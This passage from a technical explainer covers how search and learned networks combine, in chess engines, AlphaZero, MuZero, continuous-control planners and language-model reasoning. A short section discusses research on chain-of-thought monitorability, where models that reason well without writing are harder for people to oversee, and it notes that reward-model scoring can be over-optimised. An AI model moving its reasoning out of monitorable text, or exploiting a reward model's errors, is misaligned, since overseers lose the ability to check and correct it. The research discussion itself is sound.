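Newer networks play better with much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 191-million-parameter transformer that represents each square of the board separately and was trained to reproduce the results of Leela's search. With the ChessBench network's rating fixed at 2299, the transformer reaches 2374 using a single pass per move and about one fifty-sixth of the computation. When it evaluates every legal move instead, it reaches 2466. At face value, that closes about 40% of the gap between the ChessBench network and Stockfish, though the two tournaments had different entrants.

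Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve this network through self-play, training it on the results of its own search-free games. Their best version gained about 17 rating points, plus or minus 8. As a control, they trained another copy only on chess puzzles. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a search-free network plays whole games.

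The original network is weaker at long forced sequences. It solves 99.9% of one-move checkmates but only 58% of those that take five moves. It may still consider future positions, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's networks.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the same network won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues think the label "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence, because ratings for these networks come from online blitz or games between programs. Nobody has tested such a network at the slow time controls of classical chess.

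The ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rated the ChessBench networks by their games against Stockfish, and the 136-million-parameter version scored 2584 while the larger one scored 2505. In the original tournament, the larger one had the higher rating.

Search still adds a great deal of strength. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the full engines' April 2026 ratings as 3,652 (Stockfish) and 3,444 (Leela), although those come from a separate rating list. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares play with and without search in one system. Its network plays at 1,658 Elo on its policy alone and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Returns diminish, though. Going from 10,000 searches to 100,000 added only 137 points of that 1,593-point gain.

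## How reinforcement learning combines search with learned functions

A search can produce training data for a network, and the trained network can then make the next search better. AlphaZero repeats this cycle until a network that began with random weights plays at a superhuman level. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) notes that the cycle needs no human games, because the program generates all its training data by playing against itself.

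Each cycle has four steps:

1. Predict: the network takes in a position $s$ and returns a policy prior $P(s,a)$, which is a probability for each move $a$, and a value $v(s)$, which estimates the result of the game.
2. Search: Monte Carlo tree search uses the prior to decide which moves to try first and the value to judge the positions they lead to.
3. Act: the program picks a move according to how many simulations went through each one.
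4. Train: the network learns to predict those visit counts from the position alone, and to predict how the game ended.

The improved network then guides the next search. Researchers call this cycle expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as the pupil. They call the copying step distillation of search, because the network learns to reproduce a search's results without searching.

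### How the prior steers the search

AlphaZero changes plain MCTS in two ways. It replaces the random games with the network's value estimate, and it replaces the UCT rule with pUCT, which picks the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{c\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\;P(s,a).$$

As in UCT, $Q(s,a)$ is the move's average result so far and the $N$ terms count simulations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) sets $c$ to 1.25 plus a logarithm that stays close to zero until the search has run thousands of simulations.

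The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move's visit count grows, so the choice depends increasingly on the average value.

Suppose a position has three moves, X, Y and Z, to which the network gives priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. To keep the arithmetic simple, every simulation through X returns 0.4, every one through Y returns 0.8 and every one through Z returns 0.3. The network therefore strongly favours X, although Y is the best move. An untried move starts with $Q = 0$. All three scores are zero on the first simulation, so this example breaks the tie by choosing the move with the highest prior, X.

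| Simulation | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | The search tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.13 | X |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 | X |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.35 | Y |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.38 | Y |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.61 | X |
| 48 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | Z |

The first eight simulations all go to X, which shrinks its bonus enough for the ninth to try Y, which returns 0.8. The search stays with Y until the 25th simulation, when it tries X again, and it first tries Z on the 48th. After 50 simulations, X has 13 visits, Y has 36 and Z has 1. The program therefore plays Y, although the prior favoured X. If it had stopped after eight simulations, it would have played X.

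In a Go position with 250 legal moves, plain MCTS would need 250 simulations just to try each move once. A good prior saves many of these simulations, far more than a misleading prior wastes.

### How the visit counts train the network

The program turns the counts into probabilities with

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T = 1$ the example gives 0.26 for X, 0.72 for Y and 0.02 for Z. At $T = 0.25$ the program would play Y 98% of the time. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained their program on Atari video games, they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.25 in stages, so that it explored more at the start.

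The network's new target is each move's share of the visits, which is 0.26 for X, 0.72 for Y and 0.02 for Z. Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln P(s,a)$, which is smallest when the prior $P$ equals the target $\pi$. The network computes its priors from a raw score for each move, and a gradient step changes each score in proportion to $\pi - P$, which is −0.44 for X, +0.52 for Y and −0.08 for Z.

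If the network learns the target exactly, the next search of this position uses its first eleven simulations on Y. They explore the replies to Y, the answers to those replies and so on, so the second search goes deeper along the good line than the first.

Visit counts make a steadier target than average values, because a single lucky simulation can give a move a high average, while a high count requires repeated success. But a move with a tiny prior may get no visits, in which case its target is zero and its prior falls further. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors of the moves available in the current position during self-play.

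The cycle makes progress only while the search chooses better actions than the prior alone. In board games, the search is more accurate because it uses the exact rules, which let it detect any checkmate it reaches, and because its value estimates are trained on the results of complete games.

### MuZero learns the model as well

AlphaZero's search relies on the rules of the game to work out the next position, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, replaces all of this with learned functions:

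$$s^0 = h(o_1,\ldots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. Given a hidden state and a possible action, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function $f$ then returns the policy prior and value for that state. The search works as before, except that it moves through hidden states instead of board positions.

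To train these functions, the program takes a stretch of past play and feeds the actions it really took through $g$ for five steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the observed one, the predicted policy with the visit shares that the search produced at that moment, and the predicted value with a target. In a board game the target is the final result. In Atari games, which can last for half an hour, it is

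$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n},$$

the next $n$ observed rewards plus the search's own value estimate $\nu$ at the end of them. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

This training requires the hidden state only to support good predictions of reward, policy and value, not to resemble the board or the screen. MuZero can therefore ignore irrelevant detail, but people cannot directly read the futures it predicts as a series of positions. The program checks for illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended, so the network has to learn to give illegal moves low probabilities and to keep its value estimate constant after the end.

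MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without knowing the rules. On 57 Atari games it reached a median of 2,041% of the human score, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program, which was model-free.

Extra search time helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. MuZero trained on Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet it kept pace with AlphaZero, which uses a perfect model, when both searched for up to ten seconds per move. In Atari, improvement stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

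### Where the benefit of search comes from

Hamrick and colleagues separated three uses of search in MuZero: computing targets for the network to learn, choosing actions while the agent gathers experience, and choosing actions in the final test. They trained each version of the agent ten times on each of eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid).

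In the table, 0% is the score of a network with random weights and 100% is the score of full MuZero. Agents that did not use search to compute their targets looked just one step ahead instead. Agents that did not use search to act followed the policy prior.

| Search for learning targets | Search for gathering data | Search in the final test | Median strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 46.7% |
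| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Search during training accounts for about 44 of the 53 points between the first and last rows. The agent in the fourth row is amortised when it acts, since it only evaluates its policy, but it would be much weaker if search had not shaped that policy. We can therefore infer little about whether search produced an agent's behaviour from how it picks its actions today.

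During training, search helped mainly by providing better targets in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, and mainly by providing better data in the other five tasks, where acting by search took the agent to more useful situations. Using search in the final test made little difference on most tasks but a large one in Acrobot and Go. Chess seems to be more like Go, since 400 simulations per move added hundreds of Elo points to the networks of AlphaZero and Leela.

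Training with search trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning, so the small benefit from search at test time may be due as much to the tasks as to MuZero.

After training, the agents were also tested with larger searches on every task except Go. With their normal budgets of 10 to 50 simulations, they scored 7.4 percentage points higher than without search. With 625 simulations, they scored 4.7 points lower than with their normal budgets. The larger searches lowered scores on Minipacman, raised them slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban, and had no overall effect on the other tasks.

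One possible cause is that small errors in the learned model add up over longer imagined futures. To check, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the model with the real simulator. Performance usually rose with more simulations, but the median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 points, so the model was not the only weak part.

### Value errors away from the usual path

The clearest evidence came from replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Sokoban has five actions, so five expansions are enough to estimate the value of each one, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. With any amount of this search, even using the real simulator, the agent did much worse than when it followed the policy prior without searching. Since the simulator was exact, the errors must have come from the value function.

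A value function is trained on the situations the agent encounters, which follow mostly from its usual actions. It therefore has little data on what happens after an action that the policy almost never takes. A search that tries every action relies on the value function's estimates for these rare actions too, and then picks the action with the highest estimate.

A small example shows how much damage search can do by over-optimising a proxy, in this case the value function. Suppose the usual action is worth 0.6 and the value function estimates it correctly. Each of four unusual actions is worth 0.4, but its estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, independently of the others. These errors average out to zero. Yet the chance that at least one of the four estimates is 0.7 is $1 - (1/2)^4$, or 94%, and whenever that happens the search chooses an action worth 0.4 over the one worth 0.6.

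The pUCT rule gives some protection, because it rarely visits actions with a low prior. In the worked search, it first tried Z on the 48th simulation. But the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing with $\sqrt{N(s)}$, so a search with a larger budget visits more of the positions where its estimates are worst.

The learned model has the same weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. For every possible sequence of four or eight actions from sampled situations, the paper compared the rewards the model predicted with the real rewards. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

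They then gave MCTS a uniform prior so that it could search freely. To isolate the learned model, they also replaced the value estimates with random playouts inside it. Free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned prior, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with an exact model. In Breakout, planning never beat the policy.

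In a hybrid agent, the prior saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model and value function are fairly accurate. This also limits what the agent can discover. When He and colleagues tested agents in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors in evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent using such a model may reject a much better plan even if its search finds it. The agent therefore has to improve in smaller steps, collecting new data as it goes.

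Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar mazes. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. When the agents planned with the learned model, more search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations and sharply reduced it after that. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But performance still levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and it began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this decline to the same value errors that made breadth-first search perform so badly.

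The delivery agent with an up-to-date map did much better when the motorway closed, because it could compare complete routes. MuZero looks only some distance ahead and relies on a learned estimate for everything beyond, so an exact model of a new maze corrects the steps it simulates but not the estimate. Hamrick and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether the agent would still need the model if its policy and value function did generalise to new mazes.

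### Planners that start from a learned guess

In continuous control, the learned policy can give a planner a starting point, as in control as hybrid inference, a method from Tschantz and colleagues. The policy returns an average and a spread for the next action, a learned model predicts the state that would follow, and these two steps repeat up to the planning horizon. This gives a bell-shaped distribution over whole plans. The planner samples plans from it, simulates them, shifts the distribution towards those with more reward, and repeats. The agent then takes the first action of the final distribution's average plan.

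The spread controls how far the planner can move. In a simplified version with one steering angle, the policy suggests 0° with a spread of $\sigma$ degrees, while the reward favours angles around 10° with a spread of 5°. Multiplying the two curves gives a new average of

$$10 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 25} \text{ degrees}.$$

One update moves the angle to 8° if the policy's spread is wide ($\sigma = 10$), but to only 0.4° if it is narrow ($\sigma = 1$). Planning therefore has less influence as training narrows the spread. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the agent could save computation by ending planning once the spread is small enough. However, if the spread is narrow but centred on the wrong action, the planner can do little to correct it.

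On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the hybrid learned faster and ended with a higher score than either the policy method or the planner alone. The hybrid used the same planner, so its advantage over the planner alone came from the learned starting point. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the planner alone scored below published results for similar planners, which Tschantz and colleagues attribute to having used fewer parameters.

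TD-MPC2, a later system from 2023, became the basis for most of today's strongest hybrids of this kind. According to *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), its planner takes some candidate plans from the learned policy and the rest from its own search distribution. It refines them in much the same way, but also adds a learned estimate of the value of each plan's final state.

The standard version of TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead with 512 candidates and six rounds of refinement, so it predicts 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 states for each action. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) gives a figure of about 9,200. It also reports that TD-MPC2 outperforms DreamerV3 on average over 104 tasks. DreamerV3 learns a model too, but uses it to train a policy in advance and acts without planning.

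A horizon as short as three steps works only because the value function estimates the reward from all later steps. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes a test that removed TD-MPC2's learned reward and value functions and planned with its model alone, scoring the predicted physical states directly. On two tasks that require swinging up a pole, the planner did little better than chance with horizons of up to ten steps and needed 20 to 50 steps to succeed. At those longer horizons, agents given the exact physical state recovered their usual score of about 900. Agents working from images reached only about 550 on one task and 400 on the other, because their prediction errors built up.

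### The strongest hybrids of 2025 and 2026

TD-MPC2 differs from AlphaZero in an important way. Its policy does not learn to copy the planner. It trains separately, to choose actions that the value function rates highly. The value function then estimates how well the policy would do from each state, even though the planner is what acts. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, write the resulting error as

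$$V_\phi - V^\pi = (V_\phi - V^p) + (V^p - V^\pi),$$

where $V_\phi$ is the learned estimate, $V^p$ is the true value of following the policy, and $V^\pi$ is the true value of following the planner. More training can shrink the first difference. The second disappears only if the policy and the planner behave alike.

Several systems from 2025 reduced this gap by training the policy to imitate the planner, which brings continuous control close to AlphaZero's cycle. BMPC trains the policy only by imitation, while BOOM also trains it to maximise the learned value. Both use a single bell curve as the policy, which represents two separate good actions badly. The robot that learned to drive into an obstacle because its teacher passed on either side had the same problem.

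Ye and Elsheikh's agent, DPMPC, uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action over a series of steps and can represent distributions over actions with several separate peaks. The agent stores the results of up to two planner runs for each past situation and trains the policy to match them, giving more weight to actions that seem better than average. On a task where a simulated humanoid with hands must run, DPMPC's value estimates were off by about 7% at the end of training, compared with 29% for BOOM and 76% for BMPC.

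DPMPC averaged 745 points over seven tasks with this humanoid, whose actions each consist of 61 numbers. That was 12% more than BOOM, 57% more than BMPC and 131% more than TD-MPC2. Training it on the running task took 19 hours on a single graphics card, about half the time BOOM took.

Evers, Meo and colleagues (May 2026) report in *EfficientTDMPC* that their agent reached BMPC's final overall performance with 57% fewer steps in the environment, on 14 humanoid tasks and 28 others. Their changes mostly address the planner's tendency to find plans that the model or the value function overrates. The agent averages the predictions of four learned models, so a plan has to look good on average and not just in one of them. It also averages the estimated value after each step from the first to the sixth, which favours plans that look good throughout.

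A third change concerns distillation. To refresh its training targets, the agent reruns the planner on old situations, but it never carries out the new plans. If a plan looks good only because of an error in the value function, no new experience will correct the error, and the policy will learn to copy the plan. The planner therefore subtracts a penalty when its estimates disagree with one another. The penalty helped on tasks that can end early, for example because the robot falls over. On the other tasks it either did not help or did harm, so Evers and colleagues did not use it for them.

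PL-MPC, from September 2026, also penalises disagreement, but does so while the agent is acting. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) found the biggest improvements on two difficult humanoid tasks. The average score rose from 199 to 466 on a hurdles course and from 98 to 387 on a balancing task. But results varied widely between training runs, and on plain running the new agent scored 658, compared with 852 for the system it was built on. They also trained the agent in simulation to fit a wrench around a nut, then ran it on a real robot arm without further training. It succeeded more often than the earlier system, including on nut sizes it had not trained on.

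None of these papers tests its agent against the other two. DPMPC has the strongest claim to the best final performance on bodies with many joints, and EfficientTDMPC to the fastest learning. All three improved by making the learned estimates more reliable where the planner uses them. DPMPC and PL-MPC left the planner unchanged, while EfficientTDMPC changed the planner's horizon and objective.

### How much training can replace search

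A hybrid agent can spend computation on training or on search. Jones measured how much of one replaces the other, using AlphaZero-style agents for Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. On boards up to 9×9, an existing program plays perfectly, so Jones had a fixed standard to compare the agents against.

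Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved each network at intervals, which produced 2,800 snapshots, and rated the snapshots by playing 1,024 games between each pair. Strength rose smoothly with training compute, by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase until play was nearly perfect. An agent with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the time.

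These agents all searched trees of 64 positions per move. For the comparison with run-time compute, Jones took snapshots from the 9×9 board and varied the tree from 1 position to 512. At equal strength, each tenfold increase in training compute removed the need for about fifteen times as much run-time compute. Since $\log_{10} 15$ is about 1.18, this means roughly

$$C_{\text{run}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}.$$

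For example, an agent that needs 450 units of compute per move to play at a certain strength would need about 30 with ten times as much training, and about 2 with a hundred times as much. Further training stops reducing the compute needed per move once the search tree has shrunk to a single position.

Whether the extra training saves compute overall again depends on how many moves the agent will play. If the original training used as much compute as searching for a million moves, ten times as much training would use as much as searching for another nine million, and would save 14/15 of the search on each move. The agent would have to play about 9.6 million moves to save as much compute as the extra training used.

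The rate surprised Jones, who had expected the same gain to take much less compute at run time than in training. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve the network on every position that might come up.

The figure of fifteen comes from one game with exact rules, on a board small enough for perfect play. In MuZero's Atari games, more search stopped improving play after about 100 simulations, so beyond that point extra run-time compute could not make up for less training.

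More training compute does not always make an agent stronger. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents of different sizes on four board games. In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength rose predictably with network size. In Checkers and Oware, larger networks improved up to a certain size and then got worse. Games of these two tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, which therefore appear very often in the training data. The largest networks made more accurate predictions for these late positions but less accurate ones for the early positions that matter more for winning.

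## Language-model agents as hybrids

A language model is a network trained to predict text, and a language-model agent is a program that lets such a model act, for example by running commands or editing files. Like AlphaZero, these agents can combine learned guesses with search. But their search can happen at several levels, and some of it takes place in ordinary written language.

In a small arithmetic puzzle, the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 must each be used once to make 24. One solution is 8 × 3 × (6 − 5). The table lists five ways a system built on a language model can find it.

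| Method | What it searches | What does the scoring | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | nothing explicit | nothing explicit | the whole mapping from puzzle to answer |
| Chain of thought | any candidates that the text works through | judgements written in the text | habits of reasoning, including when to try something else |
| Best-of-n | n complete answers | an arithmetic check or a learned reward model | the model that proposes answers, and sometimes the scorer |
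| Tree search | partial answers, such as 6 − 5 = 1 with 1, 3 and 8 left over | an estimate of whether each can still lead to 24 | the proposals, and usually the estimates |
| Agent program | drafts, programs or experiments | test results, and the model's reading of them | the proposals, the reading of results and the decision to stop |

An agent program can also leave the whole search to ordinary code. For this puzzle, the model, an amortised optimiser, could write a script that acts as a direct optimiser. The script would combine two of the four numbers, then two of the remaining three, then the last two. Each pair allows six operations (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences, which the script could try in a fraction of a second.

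### What a model can do in one pass

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a forward pass, the network takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Picking the most probable token compares options, as Q-learning does, but this procedure doesn't require predicting the consequences of each option.

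A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Without one, the model has to get from the four numbers to the start of a correct expression in a single pass. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes models better at reasoning without writing. One factor was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

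$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens of a test text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, reasoned better without a chain of thought.

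Some changes to the network's architecture helped too. A December post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. This design passes data through the same layers several times, which allows more steps of calculation before each token.

These results link the ability to pretraining, but they do not show how it works. A better-pretrained model may have learned more direct mappings from question to answer, which would be amortised optimisation. It may instead have learned to carry out several steps of calculation inside its layers, or even to compare candidate answers there. Either would raise its score on a test that forbids written reasoning. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity or change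 the problems so that a learned shortcut would fail.

A correlation with perplexity cannot settle the question either, because larger networks and better data improve many abilities at once. OpenAI also calls its measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model through its written reasoning.

### Drawing many answers and keeping the best

The simplest way to add explicit search is best-of-n. The program draws n answers from the model, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. This is direct optimisation over a small random set of options, with the model acting as the policy prior.

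If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of n is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would produce a correct answer within 20 samples 64% of the time, and within 100 samples 99% of the time. The program still has to identify the correct answer, which it can do perfectly in the puzzle by checking the arithmetic. For an essay, the scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and the search can select essays that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

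Best-of-n also works on whole agent runs. *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which introduced seven machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench, reports "score@k", the best score across k attempts. The attempts are separate, so the agent can't use earlier failures to improve later attempts. MCTS, by contrast, uses the result of each simulation to choose where to search next.

### Two ways to use one reward model

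Best-of-n is a form of rejection sampling, in which a developer samples several answers from a language model, scores them with a reward model, and discards the low-scoring ones. The developer can instead use the same reward model for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights until it tends to produce high-scoring answers on the first try. This moves the extra computation from each query to training.

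Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question: A (score 9) 10% of the time, B (score 6) 30% of the time, and C (score 2) 60% of the time. With best-of-4, the program returns A if any of the four samples is A, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. It returns C only if all four samples are C, which has a probability of $0.6^4$, or 13%.

Suppose the developer then trains the model on the winners until it reproduces their distribution exactly. One sample from the new model is as good as the best of four from the old one. Repeating the process gives the results below.

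| How the answer is produced | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one sample | 10% | 30% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Original model, best of 4 | 34% | 53% | 13% | 6.5 |
| After one round of training, one sample | 34% | 53% | 13% | 6.5 |
| After two rounds, one sample | 81% | 19% | under 0.1% | 8.4 |

The last row matches best-of-16 sampling from the original model, because each winner in the second round is the best of four answers that were themselves the best of four. After a third round, one sample would match the best of 64 and be A 99.9% of the time. This process is distillation of search. AlphaZero is trained by the same cycle, but with tree search instead of sampling.

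The connection to reinforcement learning is clearest when the scorer gives only a pass or a fail. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ passes and 0 if it fails. If we sample from the current model and train only on the answers that pass, the average gradient step is in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y)\big] = \nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(y)\big].$$

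The right-hand side is the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, so this first step is a policy-gradient step. The procedure remains reinforcement learning if the developer draws fresh samples after every step, but it becomes imitation of a fixed dataset if the developer keeps training on the first batch. Most reinforcement-learning methods replace $R$ with the advantage, which makes individual steps less noisy without changing the average direction.

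As with other learned policies, the training saves compute overall only after enough queries. Replacing best-of-16 with a single sample saves 15 samples per query, so 100,000 queries would offset training that used as much compute as drawing 1.5 million samples. Because of the amortisation gap, a real network would need more queries to offset its training or would give somewhat worse answers.

Like the searching delivery agent, best-of-n responds to a new reward model immediately, while the trained model needs retraining. However, best-of-n can only choose among the answers the model generates, so it may find nothing good under an unusual new objective.

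### Scoring partial answers

Best-of-n wastes computation when an early mistake ruins an answer, because it finishes the answer anyway. A tree search scores partial answers and extends only the promising ones. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao, Yu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on puzzles like the one above. The model proposed ways to combine two of the remaining numbers, then judged whether the numbers left over could still make 24. The program kept the five best partial answers at each step.

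GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with a single chain of thought and 74% with the tree search. With 100 chains of thought per puzzle, it solved 49%, even though only one of them had to be right. GPT-4 predates today's reasoning training, so the result is better evidence for the value of scoring partial answers than for what current models need.

The tree search depends heavily on its learned estimates. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 can make 24 as (6 × 8) ÷ (5 − 3). If the model rated the first step, 6 × 8 = 48, as hopeless because 48 is already twice the target, the search would discard a branch that contains a solution. It could not return to that branch later, unlike AlphaZero's search, which can return to a move it has neglected.

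### Whether a chain of thought is a search

Reasoning models write long chains of thought by default. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly fine-tune a model on long written examples of reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing a number with the known answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes the training as "unlocking" the ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

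Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the GPT-5.6 models of July 2026 each have five or six effort settings, and one mode uses four subagents to work faster. A chain of thought therefore uses an adjustable amount of run-time compute, but people disagree about whether it counts as direct optimisation.

One argument that chain-of-thought reasoning is direct optimisation starts from the fact that each token a model writes becomes input to the next pass through the network. A single pass has a limited number of steps, but the model can carry out a longer calculation over many passes. It can also write out candidate answers and test them against the objective in the prompt. For example, if asked to make 24 from 3, 5, 6 and 8, it might write that 8 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 22 is too low, that 6 × 5 − 8 + 3 = 25 is too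 high, and that 8 × 3 × (6 − 5) = 24 works.

The opposing argument is that the model learned every step of this in training. It writes "too low, try again" because such phrases led to reward in the past, and the checker that gave the reward is usually absent when a user asks a question. The model may have no explicit score for its options and no record of which ones remain untried. Another model could recognise the answer at once and still write the same three lines, because it learned to include failed attempts as a style of presentation.

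The two arguments are about different levels. Choosing each next token is amortised, since a learned function supplies the probabilities. But a learned policy can carry out a search, just as a person can learn the steps of long division. A chain of thought is direct optimisation when the answer really depends on comparing candidates against an objective, and amortised optimisation when the model recalls a method and applies it. The same model probably does both, depending on the question.

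We can test for that dependence by changing a step in the text, such as by marking a correct candidate as wrong, and checking whether the final answer changes. A change would show that the answer depends on the written comparison. If the answer stays the same, the model may have produced it without using the comparison, or it may have corrected the altered step.

### What the experiments on backtracking found

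Several 2025 studies used Countdown, a version of the number puzzle with a different target each time. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of similar size with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

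When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a few examples of these behaviours and then repeated the reinforcement learning, Llama caught up with Qwen. It did about as well when the examples showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers. This suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened search habits the models already had, and that these habits mattered more than whether the answers in the examples were correct.

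Learned search habits can also be inefficient. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared backtracking within one long chain of thought with drawing many separate answers. With equal compute, backtracking did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku. One reason the paper gives for the Countdown result is that training on fixed records of a search can lock a model into that search's strategy, even when a better one exists. Models that could backtrack gained much more from later reinforcement learning than models that could not.

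In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025), Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli found that the models they examined did not search systematically. The models' chains of thought revisited options, contained invalid steps and sometimes reached conclusions that did not follow from the reasoning. They argue that such wandering can be good enough for simple problems but fails quickly as problems get harder.

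Together, these results support the view that reasoning models have learned to search, though often not very well. The models tested are at least a year older than today's, and Countdown is unusual in that every candidate has an exact score. Current models may search more systematically, or may need to write out less of their search because they can do more in each forward pass.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

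Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model solutions it could not produce before or only makes existing ones more probable. The usual test compares the original and trained models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more probable, the original model should match the trained one when k is large enough.

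In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the original models solved more when each had many. Most of the trained models' correct solutions were ones the original models could already produce.

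For example, suppose the original model solves problem X 20% of the time and problem Y 2% of the time, and training raises the success rate on X to 90% but lowers it on Y to 0.1%. With one sample per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 samples per problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves Y only 23% of the time. The chess network that almost stopped playing a winning line during self-play had a similar problem.

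*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion after training a small model for much longer (over 2,000 steps) on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve, however many times it tried. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest.

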